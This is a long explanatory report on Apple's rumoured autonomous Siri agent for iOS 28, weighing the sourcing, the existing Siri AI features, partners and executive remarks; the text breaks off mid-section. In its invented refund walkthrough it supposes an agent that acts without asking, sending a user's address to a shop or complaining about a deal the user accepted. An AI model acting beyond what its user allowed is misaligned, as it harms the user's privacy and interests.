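# Apple's planned autonomous Siri agent for iOS 28: what it is reported to do and how good the evidence is

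## Siri AI in 2026 and what an agent would add

Siri, the assistant built into Apple's devices, answers spoken or typed requests and carries out actions such as setting a reminder. On November 8, 2026, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company was exploring how to make Siri more independent. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), this future Siri would take on ongoing jobs, remember what the user wants done, and keep working toward it without a new command for every step. Gurman's report connects the change with iOS 28, the iPhone operating system that should arrive in fall 2027.

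Apple has not announced an autonomous Siri agent. As of November 13, 2026, its online newsroom's list of news about Apple Intelligence (the company's name for its AI features) had no item on an agent or on iOS 28. The planned agent therefore has no official name, feature list or date. Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, writes that it could come "as early as next year", which gives an earliest plausible date but no latest one.

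The chief executive in that title is John Ternus, who ran Apple's hardware engineering until September 1, 2026. In June, Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) gave that date for the handover from Tim Cook. Chawake reports that Ternus is pressing engineers to speed up the company's AI plans. Craig Federighi, the senior vice president of software engineering, is responsible for the operating systems and usually speaks for Apple about Siri in public. Mike Rockwell leads Siri's engineering.

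### What Apple released in 2026

The Siri people can use now is already very different from the one they had at the start of the year. On June 8, 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, which it called an entirely new version of the assistant. Users can hold a conversation with it and ask follow-up questions. It draws on personal context, meaning information from the user's messages, mail, photos and other apps, so someone who needs a hotel confirmation number can ask Siri to look for the email that contains it. It can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen and search the web for current information. A separate Siri app stores past conversations and syncs them between devices.

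The AI models behind these features run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for heavier requests, which is designed so that Apple can neither read nor keep the data. Apple built the new Siri in partnership with Google, according to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*. Apple restricted Siri AI to recent devices (on the iPhone, the 15 Pro and later) and said in June that iPhone and iPad users in the European Union would not get it at first. In China, Apple still had to meet regulatory requirements.

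Trade sites disagree about which version of iOS 27 brought Siri AI to the public. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 28*, an article on the German site Apfelpage, credits iOS 27.2. Apple's own notice settles the point against that. On September 14, 2026, the day iOS 27 came out, Apple (2026) wrote that Siri AI was "now rolling out as a beta in English", with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to follow in October. The extra languages probably caused the confusion. Apple put them into the first test version of iOS 27.2 two days later, as Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, reported, and the finished update came out on October 26, the date of Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*. For many people outside the English-speaking countries, then, iOS 27.2 really was the first version with a Siri AI they could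 use in their own language. (German was not among the five, so this doesn't fully explain what a German site wrote.)

Apple released Siri AI as a beta in September and has not clearly said that the beta is over. A beta is software that a company lets people use while still testing it. Apple confirmed the label on September 9, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026), and repeated it on release day. By late November, the main text of Apple's product page for Siri AI no longer used the word. That is weak evidence that the beta has ended, since advertising copy often leaves such labels to the small print, and none of the headlines in Apple's newsroom list announces an end to it.

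The usage caps mentioned in AppleInsider's title may matter more for an agent than the label does. *WWDC26* (2026), Apple's overview of its June announcements, explains that some Apple Intelligence features have daily limits because they depend on powerful server models. Most paid iCloud+ plans raise those limits. A job that runs for days could use such models many times, and it is unclear from the reports on the planned agent who would pay for that.

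### What makes an assistant an agent

An agent here means an AI system that receives a goal, chooses and takes a series of actions, checks the results, and continues until it meets the goal or must ask the user something.

Suppose a user has returned a pair of shoes and wants the refund. The agent's goal is to get the money back on the user's card. It makes a plan, which might be to find the order, look up the shop's terms and then check for the payment. It acts on the first step by searching the user's mail, and observes the results. If the shop has emailed to promise a refund within ten working days, the agent revises its plan to check again after that period. If no money has arrived by then, it might write to the shop. The loop stops when the payment appears. It also stops, at least for a while, when the agent has to ask the user something, such as whether store credit would be acceptable.

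An assistant handles the same refund as separate requests. The user asks whether the money has arrived, and Siri checks, answers and waits for the next request. Ten days later, the user has to remember to ask again.

Siri AI can already do several steps in a row, so that ability alone does not make an assistant an agent. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) gives an example from the September launch in which a user asks what a family member suggested doing on an upcoming visit. Siri searches the messages and finds that the relative wanted to bake a family recipe. It can then find the recipe in an older email and add the ingredients to the grocery list in Reminders. The task uses three apps, and each step depends on the one before. This is at least close to one short pass through the loop, although the example does not show what happens if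 the email is missing or contains the wrong recipe.

In the recipe example, the task ends once the ingredients are on the list. In retelling Gurman's report, Levytam (2026), in *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027 [Gurman]*, distinguishes the present Siri, which handles individual commands, from a future one that could keep pursuing tasks between conversations. A task that stays open in this way, like the refund, is a standing task. A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent steps, often spread over hours or days. Some tasks are both, but watching for a single payment is a standing task with very few steps, and planning and booking a two-week trip in one afternoon is a long-horizon task that may leave nothing open by the evening.

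Apple already offers some of what an agent would need. A Safari feature called Notify Me watches a web page for a change, such as a lower price or a restock, and alerts the user, who then has to do the buying. In the Shortcuts app, a user can describe a routine in plain words and get an automation that connects actions across several apps. The automation follows a fixed sequence and does not work out another way to reach the user's goal when something unexpected happens. An agent would have to combine watching for changes over time with acting across apps, and also decide what to do next.

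Joining steps into one task is hard because errors accumulate. Suppose that a system gets each step right 95% of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of Siri), that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the job. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 86% for three steps, as in the recipe example, and about 36% for twenty. An agent that notices a failed step and tries another way can do far better than this, which is why the observing and revising parts of the loop matter so much. An agent that fails to notice builds each later step on a wrong result. The user is also less likely to catch the mistake, because a standing task is meant to run without the user checking each answer, as they would when making requests one at a time.

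### What "iOS 28 in fall 2027" means

Apple releases new versions of its operating systems once a year, on a fairly fixed schedule. It previews them at its developers conference in June and gives developers a test copy the same day. A public beta follows in July and the finished software in the fall, usually close to when new iPhones go on sale. In June, MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) correctly took "fall" to mean September. According to Apple's newsroom archive, the company previewed iOS 26 on June 9, 2025 and released it on September 15, then previewed iOS 27 on June 8, 2026 and released it on September 14. The gap was exactly fourteen weeks both times.

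Software that Apple releases between September 2025 and September 2026 has "26" in its name, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple releases iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26, watchOS 26, tvOS 26*. By the same rule, iOS 28 is the software for September 2027 to September 2028. If Apple keeps to its habits, it will preview iOS 28 in June 2027 and release it in mid-September.

Apple's present silence is poor evidence for or against the reports, because Apple would not normally present iOS 28 for about another six months. "In iOS 28" and "in fall 2027" are also separate claims, although news stories tend to treat them as one. Apple adds features throughout the year in smaller updates such as 27.2 and 27.3. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) describes one such addition, which belongs to iOS 27 but will reach the public at least half a year after iOS 27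 did. Apple could similarly preview the planned agent in June 2027, call it an iOS 28 feature, and deliver it in spring 2028.

### Evidence about an unannounced product

Most press reporting on the planned agent relies on unnamed sources. *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (Bloomberg, May 28, 2026) described a redesigned Siri and a new chatbot-style app. In Bloomberg's usual wording, it cited information Bloomberg had viewed and people with knowledge of the company's plans, who asked for anonymity because the software was not yet public. Eleven days later, Apple presented a new Siri with its own app. Reporting of this kind can therefore be good, and it is often the only way to learn of a plan before Apple wants it known. But that software was nearly ready to show in late May, while the November report came out about seven months before the likely preview of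 iOS 28, and the word used in retellings is "exploring". At that stage, Apple can still shrink, delay or drop a project even if the reporting was accurate.

MacDailyNews, Levytam and Schwarzenbach all retell the same Bloomberg newsletter, so they count as one report, and their agreement doesn't make the newsletter's claims more reliable.

Apple's own job advertisements are evidence independent of Gurman's sources. In *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*, Pandey (2026) found new listings that point to a personal agent able to complete complex tasks for its user, and compared the idea with Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The listings are good evidence that Apple wants to hire people for this work, but much weaker evidence about what it will ship or when, since companies also hire for projects they later abandon.

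Apple's public statements about released software are usually reliable on what a feature is meant to do, though not necessarily on how well it works. Its statements about future software deserve more caution. Axios noted in June that Apple had promised its forthcoming conversational, context-aware Siri two years earlier. Federighi told reporters at the same event that it was "very early days" for agents doing helpful long-horizon tasks.

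The firmest evidence is software that people can run, including test versions, because anyone with the right device can check it. According to AppleInsider, developers with the iOS 27.3 beta can already have Siri handle some tasks in apps. Apple may change a beta before release, and neither beta nor released software shows what the company will add a year later. But both show how much of the groundwork exists, especially the frameworks through which apps offer their actions to Siri.

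Further evidence comes from researchers' controlled tests of other agents that operate phones, and from agents that rival companies have in public use. This evidence can show whether the reported abilities are feasible and how such systems tend to fail, but not that Apple will match the best of them. A good score on a fixed set of test tasks also may not carry over to a user's phone with its own apps, accounts and unfinished tasks.

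Siri's own history is the most useful evidence about the date. Apple promised new Siri abilities in 2024 and delayed them once before aiming for iOS 26.4. In February 2026, Gurman reported that they would miss that target because of accuracy problems. At the end of March, MacRumors reported in *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026) that the next beta also lacked them, and it expected them in iOS 27. The same abilities had then slipped at least twice, the second time from a target only months away, and fall 2027 is further off.

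## What unnamed sources say the agent would do

The reporting on the planned agent began on November 8, 2026, when Gurman published *Apple Explores Turning Siri AI Into ChatGPT Dots-Like Agent; iOS 28 Shake-Up* in Power On, his Bloomberg newsletter. The passage about Siri's future is only a few sentences long. MacRumors quoted it in English, and *苹果AI计划曝光：古尔曼称最早明年让Siri更像智能体* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), translates it. Gurman wrote that OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Grok keep track of goals, work out what has to happen next and continue without the user starting every step. He had been told that Apple ultimately wants to move in this direction too, and he believes it could make Siri more like an agent as early as 2027.

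Gurman's sources gave him only the ambition, and the date is his own expectation. He may have good reasons for it that he did not print, but he did not write that anyone at Apple had given him a year. *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 '가속' 압박* (송 [Song], 2026), an article on the Korean site Wikitree, also separates what Gurman had heard from what he thinks. It repeats his remark that demand from consumers and the market leaves Apple little choice, which is an argument from competition that an outsider could also make.

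The retellings soon presented Gurman's belief about the date as something he had been told. A few lines before the quotation, 凤凰网 writes that Gurman had learned that the change might come next year. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) attributes the 2027 date to "his sources". The same article warns that the story rests on unnamed sources and a single newsletter, but the date has even weaker support, because it is only Gurman's belief.

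Two reports citing the same newsletter also differ in how certain they make the plan sound. On November 8, Seyfferth (2026), in *Apple prüft laut Bloomberg einen Siri-Agenten für iOS 28*, wrote that Apple "erkundet" (is exploring) such a Siri, "möglicherweise" (possibly) from iOS 28. A day later, Schwarzenbach wrote that Apple was working on it "mit Hochdruck" (flat out) and that the agent was "voraussichtlich" (expected) in iOS 28. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*, was more cautious on November 10, writing that the form of the agent is open and that Apple may not pursue the plan at all. That caution may not come from Gurman, since 송 credits MacRumors with the similar remark that nobody yet knows how Apple would carry out the plan if it goes ahead.

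The reports also tie the agent to iOS 28 less firmly than many headlines suggest. The "shake-up" in Gurman's title refers to how Apple develops iOS 28. MacDailyNews connects the agent with that change in process, which is meant to speed up AI progress. According to 송, Gurman named iOS 28 as the next big software milestone, but this does not confirm that the agent will be in it.

### The report of November 19

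Eleven days after the newsletter, Gurman published a firmer report. Six Colors' *Apple staffing up AI agent developers* (2026) quotes its opening, where Gurman writes that Apple "is developing its own autonomous artificial intelligence agent". The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026) opens with the same words, so it is a copy of Gurman's report rather than independent confirmation.

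Levytam (2026), in *Apple Is Building an AI Agent to Use Apps, Browse the Web*, lists three abilities that the newsletter had not attributed to the agent: navigating apps, browsing the web and writing code. The article also attributes to Bloomberg a date of "as early as late 2027". The abilities come from job listings that Apple had posted on its website that week, so the evidence for them is Apple's own description of what it wants to build rather than an anonymous remark.

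The newsletter and the job listings may not be about the same project. mobiFlip's *Siri AI* (2026) assumes that they are, and says the Siri agent is due next autumn. But the opening sentence of the November 19 report does not mention Siri, and writing code is an unusual task for a phone assistant. Apple could be building one agent for all its devices, or a Mac tool that shares some technology with Siri. A single project seems somewhat more likely, because the dates are close and Gurman compares both efforts with much the same rivals.

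A Siri that is "more like an agent" in 2027 could still fall well short of Dots. Before Apple presented Siri AI in June, Cult of Mac (2026) quoted Gurman describing the goal of the overhaul then under way as a "systemwide AI agent with deep integration across applications", but the Siri AI that Apple then released mostly waits for requests.

### Operating Apple's own apps

Gurman wrote about app control on November 8, but as a feature of iOS 27.3. Rechsteiner explains that users of the developer beta can ask Siri AI which tasks it can do in Apple's own apps and then have it do them. Gurman reported that this could reach everyone in December. 송 also gives December and says the feature covers 15 Apple apps, with examples such as tidying Safari tabs and editing messages.

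AppleInsider's headline gave spring 2027 as the date for the wider control of Apple's apps. December is probably the correct reading of the newsletter, because Rechsteiner and 송 both give December for Apple's apps and spring for other companies' apps. AppleInsider seems to have applied the spring date to both.

The planned agent would need to be able to perform these actions. 송 cites another outlet's point that such tools carry out a user's request, which is different from giving the assistant a goal to pursue. So until November 19, reporting on the agent itself only implied that it would operate apps. The later report states firmly that Apple is hiring people to build this ability.

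It is less clear how much "operating" covers. Levytam describes an agent that can navigate apps, which might mean calling the actions an app declares through App Intents, or screen operation, where the agent reads the display and taps like a person. mobiFlip uses a weaker verb, "durchforstet" ("combs through"), which would also fit an agent that can look up an order but not cancel it. Cancelling an order is much riskier than looking it up.

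### Operating other companies' apps and websites

The newsletter's claims about third-party apps also concern iOS 27. According to Rechsteiner, Gurman expects support in spring 2027 as part of a "preview". Apple opened the necessary interfaces to developers with the first beta of iOS 27.3. 송 cites the site iThinkDiff, which expects the feature in iOS 27.5 or 27.6, before Apple's developers conference in June. If that is right, the first third-party apps would be ready for Siri at about the time Apple would normally preview iOS 28. But this is one site's estimate and does not come from Gurman's sources.

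Several retellings present App Intents as Apple's great advantage. Rechsteiner correctly attributes this opinion to 9to5Mac, another Apple news site, which thinks the framework could help. Schwarzenbach's article instead presents the framework as an excellent technical basis that Apple already has. The argument is reasonable, since an agent can use a declared action more reliably than a button it has to find on the screen. But this only works for apps whose developers have declared the action, and an airline or a small shop may see little reason to do so.

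The agent would need the web for everything else, and browsing appears only in the report of November 19. mobiFlip describes it as searching the web and finding things for the user. It is unclear from this whether the agent could log in to an account, fill out a form or pay. An agent that can't do at least the first two could do little with most "services".

### Keeping track of a goal

The newsletter focuses on goal tracking, but links it to Siri by comparison with other products. Gurman described what Dots, Muse and Grok do, and his sources told him that Apple ultimately wants to move in the same direction. Levytam spelled out that comparison on November 8, writing that a future Siri "could" keep pursuing tasks between conversations, and MacDailyNews did the same a day later, writing that Apple is "exploring" a Siri that remembers what the user wants done.

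The fullest description has the same origin, but it is of the three rival products rather than the new Siri. According to iThinkDiff, as 송 relates it, those agents remember a user's projects and preferences, watch for changes, bring up information without being asked, and decide for themselves when to pause or resume.

One headline hints at related work at Apple. By November 9, iClarified, the site Levytam writes for, was carrying *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context*. A headline is thin evidence, and personal context is only part of what goal tracking needs. That context can tell Siri that the user bought shoes from a certain shop. To track a goal, Siri would also need a record of what the user wants to happen, how far the task has progressed, when to check again and what counts as finished. It would have to update that record whenever something changed, including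 what the user wants.

### Working out the next step

The evidence for this is the same sentence about the three rivals, which includes the word "ultimately". In the passage, as MacRumors relayed it, Gurman does not explain how Siri would choose its steps or whether it would show the user a plan first.

According to The Straits Times, the job listings describe an agent that handles multistep tasks. That could involve real planning but does not have to, because a fixed automation in the Shortcuts app is also multistep. AiSeek's *Apple plans an autonomous assistant to handle multistep tasks across apps* (2026) also describes the assistant as coordinating specialised sub-agents, helper agents that each take one part of the job. That would imply some planning, since a coordinator has to divide up the work. But AiSeek is an aggregator whose text looks machine-made, so the detail is only a lead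 to check against Apple's own listings.

### Long tasks without supervision

MacDailyNews, Schwarzenbach, Rechsteiner, Gizchina and 凤凰网 report no plan to start with a modest agent and add long autonomous tasks in a later version, and the passage they retell contains no such plan either. That would be a sensible way to build the agent, and it would fit Federighi's remark in June that it was "very early days" for agents on long-horizon tasks.

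According to the passage, Apple "ultimately" wants a Siri like Dots, while next year's Siri could be "more like" an agent. A reader may infer from this wording that the full version comes later. MacDailyNews comes closest to saying so, writing that Apple could "begin shifting" Siri toward this approach as early as next year. A staged release is still an inference, though, and it doesn't establish which abilities would be in iOS 28.

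Of the abilities attributed to the planned agent, long-horizon work is the least supported by evidence. MacDailyNews suggests tracking a refund, monitoring updates on a project and putting together a weekly summary, which are all ongoing tasks with few steps that depend on each other. Gizchina describes an agent that works in the background and reports back later, but it is explaining agents in general.

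### A refund followed for a month

The news site MacDailyNews gives the refund as an example of what the plan "could mean" in practice. Neither Apple nor Gurman's sources are known to have used this example. The details below are invented to show what the job would require. A user has returned a pair of $120 shoes and tells Siri to make sure the refund arrives.

| Day | What Siri must remember | What it must check | What it must decide | What it should ask |
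|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the user hands over the job | The order, the $120, the card, and that "finished" means money on the card | The order confirmation in Mail | Which purchase the user means | Which one, if two orders fit |
| 1: the parcel is on its way | The shop's promise to pay within ten working days of receiving it | The shop's terms and the courier's tracking page | When to look again | Nothing |
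| 3: the parcel arrives | The new deadline, day 17 | The tracking page | To leave the matter alone until then | Nothing |
| 17: no payment | That the deadline has passed | The card account and new mail | Whether to wait a little longer or complain | Whether it may write to the shop |
| 20: the shop can't find the parcel | What it wrote and what the shop answered | Photos, for a picture of the courier's receipt | Whether the receipt proves delivery | Whether it may send a picture that shows the user's address |
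| 24: the shop offers $120 in store credit, or $108 on the card after a $12 fee | Both offers | Whether the shop's terms allow the fee | Whether to point out a problem with the fee | Which offer the user wants |
| 31: $108 arrives | That the user chose the $108 | The card account | That the job is finished | Nothing, but it reports the result |

On most days Siri would do nothing, and the individual actions are easy. Siri AI can already find the order in Mail. Checking the tracking page requires the browsing described in the November 19 report. Checking the card account probably requires the bank's app, where Siri depends on the bank to offer a suitable action. To write to the shop, Siri would have to send an email or use the shop's contact form.

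Remembering the goal correctly is harder. Suppose that on day 24 Siri tells the shop the user's choice but leaves the goal in its records at $120. On day 31 it sees $108, concludes that the shop still owes $12, and writes to complain about a deal the user accepted. A goal that is too loose can make Siri stop too early. If Siri has recorded only that it is waiting for a payment from this shop, a $15 refund for another item on day 10 would close the job, and the user might not notice for weeks.

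The right-hand column is partly a matter of taste. An agent that asked before every check would be little more useful than a reminder, but one that never asked would have sent a stranger the user's address and might have taken the store credit because $120 is more than $108. Most people would want something in between. A user who returns clothes every week may be happy for Siri to follow up with a shop without asking, while someone in a dispute with a landlord would not want it to send any messages.

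### Devices, price, regions and permission

MacDailyNews, Schwarzenbach, Rechsteiner, Gizchina, 凤凰网 and mobiFlip do not report which actions Apple would let the agent take without asking the user first. They also do not report which devices or regions it would support, its price, or any limit on what it could spend.

Which devices could run the agent depends partly on where it would do its work. A month-long job has to continue if the device's battery runs out, and some rival agents avoid this problem by running on virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a company's servers. Apple could use its own servers in a similar way, in which case an older iPhone might be enough, or it could keep the work on the device and require a new one. The price would probably depend on this choice too. MacDailyNews ends its article with a small always-on box called the "Apple Agent", which is the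 site's own wish, first published in February 2026, rather than a report of Apple's plans.

The two predictions about regional availability are both pessimistic. mobiFlip expects the agent to reach the European Union in 2028 at the earliest, if it is ready by then, because the arrival of Siri AI there is still unsettled and current agents from Meta and others are not available there either. For China, Gizchina cites a source on the social network Weibo who says the basic functions of the Chinese Siri must be finished first. It also reports that Apple plans to launch Apple Intelligence in mainland China in December, without Siri AI. To release the agent there in 2027, Apple would therefore first have to catch up on a whole generation of Siri.

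There is only indirect evidence about the agent's permissions. The Straits Times mentions that Apple is adding stricter warnings in macOS 27.3 for third-party tools that operate a computer, and mobiFlip notes that the job listings stress privacy. Since Apple is warning users about other companies' agents, it will presumably put some limits on its own. It is still unknown whether Siri could accept a $12 fee without asking.

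## Reports that Apple is seeking outside support

The main November reports on the planned agent do not describe Apple asking other companies for help with it. MacDailyNews' account of Gurman's November 8 newsletter covers only Apple's own plans and managers. The November 19 Bloomberg article, as printed by The Straits Times, describes an agent that Apple is hiring people to build in-house. Four days later, MacDailyNews' *Apple eyes expanded AI agent testing across Mac apps* (2026) opened by describing "internal development". Unless a more specific report turns up, the claim that Apple is seeking outside support for the agent remains unsupported.

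"Support" could mean that app makers and service companies agree to let Siri act in their products, or that AI companies supply the models. There is evidence of both for Siri AI. The Straits Times describes iOS 27.3 as groundwork for deeper collaboration between Siri AI and outside apps, for example to book a car or a restaurant table. In software news, "third-party support" usually means only that other companies' apps work with a feature. Someone may have misread reports of such support for Siri AI as Apple looking for partners for iOS 28, but this is a guess.

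The closest thing to a report that Apple approached named companies is about iOS 27. Vegvari reports in *Apple Has Three Unannounced iOS 27 Features in Development* that Apple talked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about letting their chatbots work with Siri. The information comes from Gurman, so it too relies on unnamed sources.

### Why the agent depends on other companies

In the refund example, the order page, the tracking page and the card account all belong to companies other than Apple.

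A company can open its app to Siri by declaring actions through App Intents, which Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) describes as the only framework for connecting an app with the new Siri. In June, Apple marked the older framework, SiriKit, for retirement and gave developers two to three years to move. That period ends between mid-2028 and mid-2029, so a developer could still be using SiriKit when iOS 28 comes out without having missed a deadline.

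Siri needs some cooperation from app developers even to read a user's information. Apple (2026) states that Siri's personal context extends to other companies' apps when their developers connect them with Spotlight, the device's search system. If an airline hasn't done that, Siri may still find a flight in the confirmation email, but it would miss a gate change that appears only in the airline's app.

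If a company declares no actions, the agent would have to operate the screen or use the company's website. Apple apparently wants it to be able to do this, since its job listing, as quoted by The Straits Times, mentions "general-purpose computer-use agents". Such an agent can make mistakes when a page is redesigned. Google's Tasks and Grok Bot can telephone the business instead, which could work well for a restaurant with no app but hardly at all for a card account.

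Being able to operate an app through its screen does not help Siri much if the company behind the app forbids automated use. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued publicly that such tools should operate openly and respect a service provider's decision whether to take part. Apple would find it harder than a start-up to ignore such a refusal, because it needs large companies to keep making good iPhone apps and expects them to follow its own App Store rules. A large retailer's refusal could therefore stop Siri from shopping there even if the agent were technically able to do so.

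### The discussed App Store for AI agents

On December 6, 2026, Gurman reported that Apple has discussed an App Store for AI agents. *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026) explains that downloading an app could also install an assistant made by the same developer. Gurman compares this with iMessage extensions, the add-ons for Apple's Messages app that can come with an app the user downloads anyway. Apple has not announced such a store or given a date, and "discussed" is weak wording even for a report about an unannounced product.

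The store would be separate from Apple's own agent, so the report is not evidence that Apple wants help building that agent. It does suggest another way for Siri to complete tasks. A shop's own agent could look up an order and issue a refund directly, so Siri wouldn't have to navigate the shop's website. But that agent would act for the shop and, in the refund example, might well encourage the user to take the store credit, so the user would still want an agent acting for them.

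This would work much better if an app's agent could communicate with Siri, but Quintet notes that it is unclear whether it would. An earlier version of the idea included that link. In March, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026) quoted fine print that Gurman had seen in an internal version of iOS 27: "Extensions allow agents from installed apps to work with Siri". Gurman expected the App Store to have a dedicated section for them.

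Some of the groundwork seems to exist in released software. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Siri-Unterbau*, an article on the German site ifun.de, that a developer known as pdfu found private interfaces in iOS 27 through which apps could provide their own Siri extensions. The find makes Gurman's March report more believable, but companies often leave unused code in their products, and Apple may never open these interfaces to the public.

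Apple has a strong financial reason to keep agents tied to apps. According to Quintet, Gurman estimates that the App Store brings in more than $20 billion a year and that Apple's search deal with Google brings in roughly as much. People who ask an agent to do something may not open an app or search the web, which could hurt both businesses. If agents came with apps, developers would at least still distribute them through Apple's store.

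### The arrangement with Google

Apple already relies on another AI company for Siri AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model. 송 describes the underlying technology as licensed from Google. The evidence for the price is a November 2025 Bloomberg report, published before the deal was final, which cited unnamed sources as saying that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple and Google announced the arrangement in January 2026 as a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be based on Gemini.

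Federighi has described Google's role more narrowly. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes him as saying in June, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none". He added that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys. This is compatible with Stan's account, because a custom model made for Apple is not one that Google offers to its own users. The headline alone could wrongly suggest that Siri AI contains nothing from Google.

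MacDailyNews, The Straits Times and Quintet do not report that the arrangement covers the planned agent, though extending it would be natural. A deal described as multi-year in January 2026 should still be running in fall 2027, and Apple would have little reason to build the agent on a completely different model from the rest of Siri. However, Google has its own agent in Tasks, and Apple may not want a direct competitor to supply the most important part of a rival product.

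Apple also seems to be leaving room for other suppliers. The private interfaces that Nicolas describes could let an outside model replace the server model behind Siri AI. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026), citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that users could choose outside models for tasks such as writing and making images, and that Apple was working on something similar for Siri. Neither finding concerns the planned agent, but they make it less likely that Apple would need to look for a model supplier in late 2026, since it already had one under contract and had reportedly spoken to the obvious alternatives.

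### The talks with publishers

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was negotiating with publishers over news content for Siri AI. The talks have no reported connection with the agent. iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI News Access [Report]* (2026) describes multiyear deals that would give Siri real-time access to news. Retellings of the report differ slightly on the amount. iClarified mentions a possible nine-figure budget, which suggests a total of at least $100 million, while Mendes (2026), in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*, writes of deals worth up to nine figures, which could mean that much for a single publisher.

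A licence of this kind lets Siri read and use articles, but not act in a publisher's app, for example by cancelling a subscription. It would help an agent with a standing task such as a weekly summary. The talks are also a sign that Apple is willing to pay outsiders to make Siri more useful. But publishers have articles to sell, and Apple would be more likely to expect a restaurant-booking service, which does not, to take part for free in return for customers.

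### What a service company gains and risks

Developers would mainly gain orders, since someone who asks Siri for a table on Friday may never open a booking app, and the reservation goes to a service that Siri can use. Apple may also bring these requests to new devices. Snell (2026), in *Siri AI and iPhone apps are the cornerstones of Apple’s hardware strategy*, connects the apps that Siri can control with Apple's plans for future hardware. If Apple's rumored glasses can use iPhone apps through Siri, a developer could reach people wearing them without writing a separate app. iMore's *Apple’s rumored glasses need a Siri AI I can actually rely on* (2026) is more doubtful. It raises concerns about developer support and notes that two million apps will not automatically become useful voice commands.

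If several services can book the same table, Siri also has to choose one. MacDailyNews, The Straits Times and Quintet do not report how it would choose. Google's payments to Apple for its place in iPhone search show that such a choice could be worth a lot of money. A ride company might one day pay to be Siri's first choice, which would benefit the company and Apple, but not obviously the user.

The most serious risk for a large company is losing its direct relationship with customers. A shopper who browses an app sees advertisements, offers and other products, whereas an agent buys only what it was sent to buy. Perplexity argued in 2025 that easier shopping should mean more sales, but that Amazon cared more about showing people ads and sponsored results. The conflict of interest is real, although this account of Amazon's motives comes from a rival in the middle of a lawsuit.

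An invented example shows how the gain and the loss compare. A food delivery service takes 1,000 orders a day and earns $4 on each, plus $1 per order from advertisements in its app. If 200 of those orders move to Siri, the service loses $200 a day in advertising and needs 50 additional orders to make up for it. If Apple also charged $1 for every order through Siri, the service would lose $400 a day on those 200 orders and earn only $3 on each new one, so it would need 134 additional orders. A small service in a big city may find that growth quite easy because it can take customers from others. The market leader already has most of the customers, so it has more reason to refuse.

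The $1 fee is also invented, and neither Quintet nor The Straits Times mentions a plan to charge one. But a company deciding whether to open its app has to consider that Apple could introduce a fee once customers are used to ordering through Siri.

It is also unclear who would pay for mistakes. If Siri books the wrong night, the restaurant has an empty table and the customer may blame the booking service, the restaurant or Apple. Banks have especially little reason to take part, because they earn nothing when Siri checks whether a refund has arrived and could lose a lot of money if a login is stolen. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, has warned people not to give AI agents their financial account logins, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Apple acknowledges the problem in general terms in its job listing, which states that agents that use credentials need strong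 permission models. The bank in the refund example may therefore be harder to persuade than the shop, even though Siri would only have to view the account.

AI companies have another reason to be cautious, because Apple plans to compete with them and also sets the rules on its devices. The Straits Times reports that turning on computer control for an outside agent such as ChatGPT takes 14 steps in the test version of macOS 27.3, up from four. Apple says the change protects users, but some AI companies see it as an attempt to slow them down. The US Justice Department has sued Apple over blocking other companies' access to features and hardware.

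Smaller developers may delay supporting Siri because they can't win customers through its new functions before spring 2027. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, argues that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri behind faster competitors. A developer with time to support only one agent next year might reasonably start with one that people already use, such as Muse, which was the second most popular free app in Apple's store on November 19.

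## What Apple has said in public

Apple executives spoke on the record about AI agents several times in 2026, all before Gurman's November 8 newsletter, but they named no product and gave no date. With these remarks and the job listings Apple posted later in November, the evidence that Apple is interested in agents no longer depends on unnamed sources.

### Federighi and Rockwell in June

Federighi told reporters after the opening presentation of Apple's developers conference on June 8, 2026, that it was "very early days" for helpful long-horizon agent tasks. In the same sentence, quoted by Axios, he added, "but we're all building on agentic architectures at this point". He probably meant designs built around a loop of acting and checking, which Siri AI already needs in some form for tasks like the recipe example. Federighi was apparently saying that Apple and its rivals have the basic design,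 but that long tasks do not yet work well enough to help people much.

He also told the reporters that Apple's own developers use agentic coding tools, and that people who experiment with agents run them on Apple hardware in more controlled environments. Both examples are about experts, and an engineer who runs an agent on a spare Mac can limit the damage if it deletes the wrong files. Most people keep their messages, photos and bank apps on their iPhone.

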